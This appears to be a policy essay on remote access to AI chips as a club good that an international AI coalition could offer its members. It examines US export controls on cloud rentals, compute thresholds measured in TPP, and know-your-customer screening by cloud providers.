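# Remote cloud compute as a benefit that an AI coalition can reserve for its members

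## Renting AI chips at a distance and the idea of a club good

Remote access to AI chips means using them over a network without owning them. A company in Shanghai can train a model on processors in Indonesia and pay for the time it uses. A group of states that wants to cooperate on advanced AI, for instance by agreeing on safety rules, needs a benefit that it can give to states that join and withhold from states that don't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using the chips themselves, because companies must keep buying new generations of them to stay competitive, which would give states a reason to join a regime that controls the supply. Renting is a variant of this offer in which the coalition keeps the chips and gives members only the use of them.

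Whether such an offer could work depends on what kind of good rented computing power is. Economists sort goods by two properties, and judging rented computing power by them requires a little knowledge of the machines and the rental market.

### What the chips do

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or the newer B200, is a processor designed for the huge volume of arithmetic that AI models require. "Compute" usually means the computing power that these chips supply, measured by amount and time of use. A large AI data center holds tens of thousands of these chips, links them with fast networking so that they can work on a single problem, and provides electricity and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and that such a facility can cost several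 billion dollars.

Developers use the chips to train models and then to run them. During training, the chips process a huge amount of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference. One copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs so many copies at once that the total is large. The same paper collects estimates from around 2020 in which inference accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and about 90% of Amazon's machine-learning workload. For anyone who wants to share chips, the pattern of demand matters as much as its size, because a training run occupies one large block of chips without a break, while inference rises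 and falls with the number of people asking questions.

### Who rents to whom

Most AI developers do not own such a facility. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, attribute this to the large upfront cost and to economies of scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China. Smaller specialists, or "neoclouds", mainly rent out AI chips. Resellers buy capacity from a provider and rent it to their own customers, while landlords supply a building, power and cooling for servers that someone else owns. One rental can thus involve a landlord, a chip owner, a reseller and a customer, each in a different country.

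*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a typical case. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips (which include the B200) through a data center in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. The customer in such a rental opens an account, sends its programs and data over the internet, runs them, and downloads the results, and the provider charges by usage. Someone who rents chips can run nearly any program on them, including one that trains a new model, whereas a chatbot's user gets answers from a model that another company has chosen and runs.

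Chips rented remotely are more than sufficient for training frontier models (the most capable of their time), for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work. Tan points out that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, still need chips on site.

Cloud providers price AI chips per chip per hour. In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53. A B200 was far more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts it at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. At that rate 15,000 B200s cost about $1.25 billion a year. The largest customers rent at roughly this scale. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent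 signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to the same number.

### Export controls, and why a rental is easier to end

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. BIS classifies goods by their technical characteristics and sorts countries into groups. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that reselling goods from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within one, can also require a license.

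A seller that needs a license may still get one, depending on how BIS reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial" the seller should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" BIS weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

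The US government has used these rules since October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. For most of that time, they barely restricted renting. In May 2026, Tan still described Chinese firms' rentals as perfectly legal, even inside the United States. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) gives its aim as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipment.

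Long before that rule, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, explained to the agency how the two forms of control differ. A government controls a shipped chip mainly at the moment of export. Afterwards it cannot see what the chip is doing or switch it off. It can punish a buyer it catches breaking the rules, and engineers are working on ways to build restrictions into the chip, but neither gets the chip back. A rental gives the customer computing power only from moment to moment. The provider already tracks each customer's usage for billing, and it can reduce or stop the service at any time.

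The comparison favors renting, but with two limits. First, Heim and Egan say that providers can exclude customers by country only if they properly check who the end user is. Second, ending the rental stops only future computing. A model that the customer has already trained is a file, which it can copy home and run on other chips. The threat of cutting off a member therefore works only while the member still needs more compute.

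### Four kinds of good

A good is *excludable* if whoever controls it can practicably withhold it from particular people. It is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) describes how economists came to classify goods by these two properties. In 1954, Paul Samuelson distinguished private goods, which are both excludable and rival, from public goods, which are neither. In 1965, James Buchanan added club goods, which a group can share among its members while excluding everyone else. In 1977, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, which are rival but hard to exclude people from. They also treated both properties as matters of degree rather than as yes-or-no tests.

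| | Rival: one person's use leaves less for others | Shareable: one person's use takes little from others, at least until a crowd forms |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to exclude people** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a swimming pool with a gate |
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: a weather forecast on the radio |

The club cell covers a wide range of goods. An encrypted television channel is at one end, since an additional subscriber doesn't affect anyone else's picture. Most clubs are more like a shared swimming pool, the example Essential Scholars (2023) use in an introduction to Buchanan's work. Many people would like to swim but few want to pay for their own pool, so they share one. Eleven swimmers can use it comfortably, but sixty would get in each other's way. Economists call such a good *congestible*, meaning that people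 can share it without loss up to some level of use, beyond which each additional user lowers its value to the rest. This is one reason most clubs limit their membership, and Buchanan's theory is largely about where to set the limit.

A good's category depends partly on how people provide it. Television was close to a public good when anyone with an aerial could watch, and encryption turned part of it into a club good. The category of compute likewise depends partly on what providers and governments do.

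### An hour on a chip, a pool of chips, and a right to use the pool

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute's high excludability and rivalry as "key attributes of a private good", but people use "compute" for at least three things, and this classification fits only one of them. A coalition can divide a private good among its members, but they can't share it the way members of a club share a swimming pool.

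An hour on a single chip is fully rival because, as the paper explains, nobody else can use computing power while one customer is using it. A provider can split a chip between two customers, but then each gets only part of it. The hour is also excludable, because whoever holds the chip controls the network connection through which users reach it and could even unplug the chip. A chip-hour is therefore a private good. Unlike bread, it can't be stored, so if the chip stands idle from two to three in the morning, that hour of computing is lost.

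Suppose a coalition has 10,000 chips and five members that each use 1,500 at the busiest time of day, for a total of 7,500. If a sixth state with the same needs joins, peak use rises to 9,000 without affecting the existing members. The new member uses chip-hours that would otherwise be wasted, so it costs the coalition little beyond electricity and administration. A seventh member raises peak demand to 10,500, and 500 chips' worth of work has to wait at the busiest time. A single large training run could fill the pool much sooner. Each chip-hour is still rival, but members can share the pool because they don't all want every chip at once. The pool is a congestible club good, and it behaves like a club good as long as it has spare capacity.

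Few AI chips were available to rent in 2026. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of companies that rent out AI chips, that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (GPUs are the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips). A coalition that planned to rent from the existing commercial market would thus have to outbid other customers or build its own capacity. However, a shortage of chips to rent does not necessarily mean that all the chips are busy. A customer may reserve thousands of chips for years and leave many of them idle at night, and different contracts could free some of that unused capacity.

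A coalition would grant a member state a standing right to use the pool on agreed terms, similar to a gym membership, rather than the pool itself or a particular hour of compute. Europe has something close to a working example in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers across its member states. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that a 2024 amendment added "AI Factories", which adapt that capacity for training AI models and offer it to European users. The right is excludable because the coalition decides who holds it. Several states can hold it at once, but it is congestible because its value depends on how many other holders use the pool at the same time.

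The terms of access can change what kind of good remote compute is. If the coalition promises a member 1,000 chips around the clock, whether or not the member uses them, it has given that member a block of chip-hours, which are private goods even if the treaty calls them something else. Many commercial rentals have this form; Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's coming capacity in contracts of five to seven years. At the other extreme, a government that controls the supply might grant a member only permission to rent, leaving it to find a provider and pay the market price. Giving another state the same permission takes nothing directly from existing members, though they may have to bid against it for the same chips.

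A pool of compute with spare capacity is therefore a club good, and so is a shared right to use that pool, but an individual chip-hour is not. A coalition that hopes to use compute as a benefit of membership needs to know whether it can keep outsiders out and how much each added member would burden the others. A provider's ability to cut off access is of little use if it doesn't know whose account it is, or if coalition members quietly rent their share to a state that never joined. Exclusion can also fail because no provider can detect a rental that the law forbids, or because no government has much incentive to stop a rental that a provider has detected. The burden of an added member depends on how much spare capacity remains. In the example above, the sixth state had almost no effect on the others, while the seventh made them wait, although both made the same request.

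## Legal exclusion: when remote use of a chip can be forbidden

A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, but it has little commercial reason to turn away paying customers. To keep outsiders off its chips, a coalition therefore needs laws that require providers to refuse them. US law matters most because it applies to most advanced AI chips wherever they are, but for nearly eighteen years it left rentals almost unrestricted. The gap dates from 2009, when BIS answered a question about computing rentals, which then had little to do with AI.

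### Why renting a computer was not an export

The main US export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", which means commodities, software and technology, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains. A chip is a commodity, but the work it does for a paying customer is a service, which the definition of "items" does not include.

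BIS had made the same distinction before that statute existed. In October 2008 it received a letter asking whether the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers, applied to companies that let customers store data or run programs on distant machines. BIS replied that the regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes the reply's further finding that the provider "would not be the 'exporter'" when a user sends the results abroad. For example, if an engineer designs a controlled aircraft part on rented computers and emails the drawings to another country, the engineer is the exporter, not the provider.

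The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered a second question, about online stores whose customers use an application on the seller's servers without downloading it. It relied on its 2009 opinion and again found no export of software. Latham & Watkins credit this answer with letting the online software industry grow quickly, since sellers did not have to treat each customer session as a possible export. Reversing it outright would therefore affect far more than AI chips.

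The two opinions answered particular questions, mostly about providers' duties, and did not grant a general permission. Freshfields points out that remote access can still count as an export if it gives the customer controlled technology, and that Americans may need a license to support certain foreign activities.

Because of this distinction between items and services, the chip controls of October 2022 largely did not restrict renting chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls did not stop data centers from serving customers in places where exporting the chips themselves required a license.

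Congress can close this gap by giving BIS the power to license remote access, and it has been working on a bill to do so. BIS can also close it by using its existing power over the chip to make the chip's license depend on whom the data center will serve.

### Licensing the access: the Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month, and the full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

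The House text adds "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 act lets the government control. It defines the term as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The Commerce secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so it would include careless access.

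The bill would forbid nothing until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, countries and customers need a license. A coalition might find this discretion useful, because BIS could exclude the countries that are not members and revise the list whenever a state joined or left. The sponsors had a narrower purpose; John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, presented the bill as a way to stop Chinese developers from using American chips in data centers outside China.

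In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, which settles more of these choices in advance. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy research group IAPS, the Senate text applies only when a "foreign person of concern" uses "Infrastructure-as-a-Service". Foreign persons of concern include the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and persons subject to their jurisdiction. The text also covers Hong Kong and Macau.

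IAPS objects that the Senate text covers only infrastructure, one of three levels at which cloud companies sell. An infrastructure customer rents machines and installs its own software. A platform customer brings its data and instructions, and the provider also runs the tools for building and training a model. A software customer gets a finished application, such as a chatbot. The same H100s can run all three. Under the Senate text, a Chinese company that could not rent bare machines could still train the same model on a provider's managed platform. IAPS would therefore add platforms to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

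The House text also seems to cover the software level, and IAPS warns that this would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary business software. The executive branch would also gain clear authority over access to finished AI models, which the government has already tried to control by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The department relied on rules about military-intelligence users, and IAPS could not tell whether the letter covered someone who only used a model online. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to settle such questions.

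If a coalition rents out chips, its exclusion of non-members has to cover the platform level to work. Otherwise, a non-member could get the same training done by buying a slightly different product. Control over finished models would be a separate benefit, which a coalition could offer or withhold on other terms.

At the end of July 2026, Freshfields described the Senate bill as still pending, with a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. In November, BIS took the other route.

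### Licensing the chip: section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the term. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are the same AI chips as before.

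Section 744.24 is an end-use control, so a seller may need a license because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if exporting it to the buyer's country would otherwise require none. For example, a company selling H100s to a data center in Norway might need a license because of how the data center will use them.

The seller first checks whether the section covers the chips. It applies to the main categories of advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and associated software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast they calculate. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a chip falls into the top category with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is also high enough. An H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800.

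The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers anywhere in the world. Shipping the H100s to Norway is an export, so the section can apply even though Norway is a US ally.

The seller then needs a license only if it has "knowledge" that the data center will use the chips to serve the wrong customers. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if the seller willfully avoids the facts, for example by not asking an obvious question. Knowledge is still harder to prove than negligence, the standard in the House bill, so a seller that makes an honest but careless mistake might be covered by the bill but not by section 744.24.

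The restricted customers are entities headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company is there. The access may be "direct or indirect", so a Beijing company is still restricted if it reaches the data center through a reseller. The location of the customer's staff when they log in doesn't matter.

Finally, the amount of computing power must be significant, which the rule defines as more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. The seller needs a license if it knows the Norwegian data center will rent 2,000 H100s to a company based in Beijing, but not if the number is 200.

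BIS reviews the applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so the rule is not an outright ban. This is somewhat useful to a supplier state that wants to bargain, because the state can approve one Chinese customer and refuse another, or approve a customer on conditions, without changing the law.

US export rules often ignore American parts in a foreign-made product if they make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that Section 744.24 makes no such exception, so a seller can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign server.

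A rule that covered only shipments would miss chips that had already arrived. BIS covers these chips by also regulating in-country transfers, which in export law include a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the Norwegian data center opens with only European customers and takes on a large Chinese one two years later, the use of its chips has changed even though they haven't moved, so the owner or operator now needs a license. This applies even if the present owner bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

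Data centers that served such customers before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a license to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threatens a company that plans to run its present chips until they wear out much less than one that needs to keep buying new chips.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption depends on which program the chips run, while the rest of the rule depends on the customer and the number of chips. The same H100s can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, so a data center that relies on the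 exemption has to know at all times what its customer is running.

**Chips inside the United States.** The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and every event that triggers a license requirement involves a foreign country. A chip sold to a data center in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese company's rental there appears to remain outside section 744.24, however large it is. The Remote Access Security Act would cover the rental, because the bill's only test is whether a foreign person is using the item from another location. This gap in the rule matters for a coalition whose chips are mostly in the United States.

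The current list of excluded countries also differs from the one a coalition would want. Section 744.24 excludes companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau, but a Brazilian, Indian or Swiss company can rent as much compute as it likes, whether or not its government has agreed to anything about AI safety. The mechanism would work equally well with another list, but BIS would have to adopt one and treat some friendly states worse than it does now.

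### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

BIS has used TPP since its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, which are less precise, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels the speed advantage. If a chip can use several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

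Nvidia lists the H100's speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's sales brochures often print speeds twice as high, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros arranged in a pattern the chip can skip. BIS uses the speed without this shortcut.

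Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them stay under the threshold of 12,000,000 and the 759th crosses it. The number falls quickly for newer chips. Rubin, in the last row, is the generation Nvidia introduced in 2026, and the figure is Nvidia's stated speed for training.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Most chips under the threshold |
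|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 85 |

The last row somewhat overstates the Rubin chip's performance, because its score is based on 4-bit numbers, which developers can use for only part of their work. On 16-bit work, 85 Rubins would do less than the table indicates.

The large rentals that prompted the rule far exceed its threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips total about 83 million TPP if each is a B200, or seven times the threshold. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s totals 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

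### What a developer can do below the line

A company with 758 H100s can't train a model that competes with the best of late 2026, but it could repeat the final training run of V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that was one of the strongest open models when it appeared in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that this run took about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 758 chips it would take about five months and, at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, cost about $7.6 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly 31 million H100 hours, which would be more than four and a half years on 758 chips.

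Both figures leave out the experiments before a final training run, many of which also fit under the threshold. Most fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, fits too. A company could also use the chips to run a model. If one copy needs three dozen chips, 758 H100s would run about twenty copies, enough for a modest commercial service or a large team of AI agents.

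A customer can also stay below the threshold by spreading its rentals across unrelated providers. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one provider linked three sites in this way, each with 300 H100s for Chinese customers, the total would be about 14 million TPP and the provider would need a license. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. But a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers has 2,800 chips, and no single provider is above the threshold. The customer could easily run a separate set of experiments at each provider, but it would struggle to train one large model across all four because training needs fast connections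 between chips.

Lawyers also describe two ways of counting computing power toward the limit. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies" at a data center. A data center can serve ten Chinese companies with 500 H100s each if the limit applies per customer, but only one if it applies per data center. A provider would want to settle the point before signing a contract.

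### Hard cases

A Singaporean subsidiary of a Shenzhen company falls under the rule because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A company whose founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore is a harder case. If Chinese investors hold, say, 30% each and none of them controls it, it may have no Chinese parent company. BIS requires data centers and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control, but the license itself depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A company could therefore leave the excluded group by setting up a genuine headquarters and holding company outside China, without changing its staff, owners or plans.

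A Chinese national who works for a French company can use any number of chips for that company's work, because Section 744.24 applies to the company rather than the individual. Nationality can matter under other export rules. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, though BIS decided in 2011 that cloud providers did not need such export licenses for their foreign IT staff. The Senate bill is less clear than the BIS rule about the French company's employee, since a Chinese citizen living in Paris might still be "subject to the jurisdiction" of China. If the employee secretly runs jobs for a company in Beijing, that company indirectly gets access. The provider would still need to know about this for the rule to apply, and nothing in the French company's account would reveal it.

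*A data center with no American chips.* The regulations can still apply, because they treat certain foreign-made products as subject to US law if American technology, software or equipment played a specified part in making them. For AI chips, this is done by the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* amended in January 2025. Morrison Foerster note that its worldwide reach survived when the November rule scrapped most of the other January changes. A chip that a European company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools can thus fall under section 744.24. Neither the rule nor that section covers a chip made without any such American contribution, so only the host state could forbid its rental, under its own law.

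Chips made by non-members limit how long exclusion can last. As non-members make more of their own chips, a growing share of the world's computing power falls outside the supplier state's law, and the coalition's offer loses value even if nobody breaks a rule.

### Objections to the rule

Critics who say BIS lacks the power to restrict remote access get their best argument from the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act. Senator McCormick, arguing for the bill, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on chips under US jurisdiction. IAPS likewise wrote that BIS did not interpret its authorities to include cloud services. Yet in November BIS began to require licenses, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that BIS relied on the 2018 act.

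BIS can answer that section 744.24 requires a license for the chip but not for the service. This is a good answer for new shipments, because the 2018 act covers exports and BIS has long controlled them by end user and end use. It is less secure for installed chips, which the same company owns and runs in the same building for one more paying customer. BIS has to maintain that the new customer changes the chips' end use or end user. A data center could reply that its end use is still renting out computing power, which BIS itself placed outside the regulations in 2009. Wiley takes a middle view, that the rule does not entirely overturn the old position but "materially narrows" it. The bill would remove the doubt, so it would be worth passing even with the rule in force.

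Another complaint is procedural: BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect without the usual period for public comment beforehand. Johnson cites a source that says agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. However, the 2018 act exempts export controls from the ordinary rulemaking procedure and from most of the related court challenges. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

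BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The authorship probably doesn't affect the rule's validity, since BIS issued it, but the agency now has to interpret and enforce a text it did not draft.

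A coalition should worry more about how easily a later government could undo the rule. The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the previous administration issued less than two years earlier and that nobody ever enforced. States that join a coalition for privileged access would want the exclusion of outsiders to rest on something harder to reverse, such as a statute or a treaty.

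Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the rules for adding up linked sites to be key subjects of the public comments. A fixed TPP threshold has an obvious defect because it measures how fast a customer can compute at one moment and ignores for how long, even though training depends on the total amount of computing. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for two years is under it despite getting more than seventy times as much computing.

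One practical reason to base the threshold on chips rather than hours is that a seller has to decide whether it needs a license before it ships the chips. At that point, it can find out how many chips a customer has reserved, but not how long the customer will use them or for what. A threshold in hours would also require continuous metering and reporting across borders. The better complaint may be that a fixed threshold will become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so the models a company can train with 12,000,000 TPP will improve every year. BIS can lower the threshold, but more small customers would then have to apply for licenses.

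**Rentals before November 2026.** Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center projects for Chinese customers were lawful. Companies that built such data centers believing the rules allowed it can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, to BIS's failure to withdraw them, and to lawyers' advice as late as July 2026 that data centers could generally sell remote access to Chinese companies.

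The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reply by pointing to the wording of its older controls, which it says already required sellers to get a license to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China. If a data center in Malaysia ordered 10,000 chips to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant, and that tenant used all of them for their whole working life, one could argue that the seller had exported them for the tenant. The 2009 opinion concerned a provider that rents out capacity, and it did not address whom the machines were bought for. The argument is much weaker for a data center that bought chips for the general market and found a Chinese customer later. Many real projects fall between these two cases, and for those the answer may depend on what the contracts said on the day the chips were shipped.

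## Customer screening: finding out who is behind an account

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a data center in Norway for 2,000 H100s. It supplies a business address, a director's passport and a bank reference. Under section 744.24, the data center's chips need a license if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But a subsidiary of a Shenzhen group could supply the same documents as an independent Singaporean company, so the data center has to find out which one it is dealing with.

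Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, can cover identity, ownership and use. Checking identity means confirming that the company exists and that the person who opened the account acts for it. Checking ownership means finding out who controls the company, and checking use means finding out what the chips are used for and on whose behalf. A company can pass one check and fail another. The Singaporean company may be real but belong to the Shenzhen group, or it may be independent but rent half its chips on to a customer in Beijing. Identity is usually the easiest to establish because governments keep registers of companies. Reliable registers of owners are rarer, and nobody keeps a register of what runs on rented chips.

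### A scheme borrowed from banking

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, mainly to catch money laundering. Microsoft suggested similar checks for AI computing, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) later set out a scheme for the US government.

They wanted the government to learn early who was training the most powerful models, wherever the customer came from, which is a different aim from reserving compute for a coalition's members. They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. They would have refused large amounts of compute only to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organizations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods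 without a license.

The scheme would apply to providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, and to customers whose total use passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the strongest models of 2023. GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have passed it. The government would review the threshold regularly.

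This threshold counts total computing, so it would eventually catch the patient customer that section 744.24 misses. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as the research group Epoch AI estimates, 758 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach the threshold in a little over two years. A provider can work out the total by converting the chip-hours on its bills into operations. Egan and Heim propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.

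For each customer above the threshold, the provider records the company's registration papers, legal status, directors and board. It also records the name, nationality, home address and identity number of each *beneficial owner*, meaning a person who owns at least 25% of the company or otherwise has substantial control over it. The provider checks these details against government registers, asks in general terms what the compute is for, and investigates anyone the customer sublets it to. It then watches for changes, such as when a customer that said it would run a finished model seems to be training a new one.

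The provider keeps most of this information and reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, heavy data traffic to or from such a country, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than today's best models need.

### Four roles for a provider

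Egan and Heim developed the idea further with a larger group in 2024. Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles and compare the providers to airlines, which governments already require to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people.

As a *securer*, a provider protects its buildings, networks and customers' models from thieves. This matters for exclusion because an outsider that steals a member's finished model doesn't need to rent chips. As a *record keeper*, the provider stores information about who used how much computing and when. As a *verifier*, it checks what customers say about themselves and their work. As an *enforcer*, it slows, limits or ends the access of customers that break the rules. The group separates verifying from enforcing because a government may order a cutoff based on its own intelligence, even if the provider's checks found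 nothing.

They judge keeping records and closing accounts "highly feasible" because providers already do both. Checking the identity of large customers is likely feasible if the process is rigorous. Most providers can keep out opportunistic thieves, but not persistent experts with plenty of money.

American law has adopted these roles unevenly:

| Role | Closest US legal requirement |
|---|---|
| Securer | BIS could ask about security measures when it approved data centers under a voluntary program begun in 2024 |
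| Record keeper | Parties to export transactions must keep records for five years |
| Verifier | The November 2026 rule requires checks on customers' ownership; a general identity check has only been a proposal |
| Enforcer | A data center abroad that lacks a license must keep restricted customers below the threshold |

The table omits two parts of the 2023 scheme. The November rule does not use a threshold based on total computing, and it appears to contain no general duty to report high-risk customers to the government.

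### The identity check that stayed a proposal

The general identity check goes back to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 out of concern about foreign hackers renting American servers. The order directed the Commerce Department to make US infrastructure providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2024, Commerce published a draft rule that would have required providers to run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models, a requirement from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

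In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described the rule as a proposal, which Commerce might update by the end of the year. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. No final rule appears to have followed, so an American provider seems to have no general duty to verify a foreign customer's identity. It must still avoid dealing with sanctioned people and companies.

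The 2024 draft would have covered accounts of every size, including a student's rented web server. It would also have covered data centers inside the United States, which section 744.24 appears not to cover. A coalition with many chips in the United States would need a similar rule.

BIS had more success with a voluntary program. From October 2024, a foreign data center could apply for approval to receive American chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS promised a "thorough" review, in which the operator might have to supply detailed information about its customers, and that the host government also had to give assurances. The program tied screening to something the operator wanted. A coalition could do the same by giving the most compute, or the quickest deliveries, to member states whose providers screen well.

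### Who owns the customer

The November 2026 rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "robust due diligence on their customers". They must look into any direct or indirect ownership or control of those customers by persons in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

This investigation covers more than whether a license is required. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 40% of the Singaporean company and can veto its budget. The stake doesn't by itself trigger the license requirement, but the data center operator still has to discover it, and then has reason to ask who will use the chips. If the fund's other companies will use them, the operator may be giving restricted customers indirect access.

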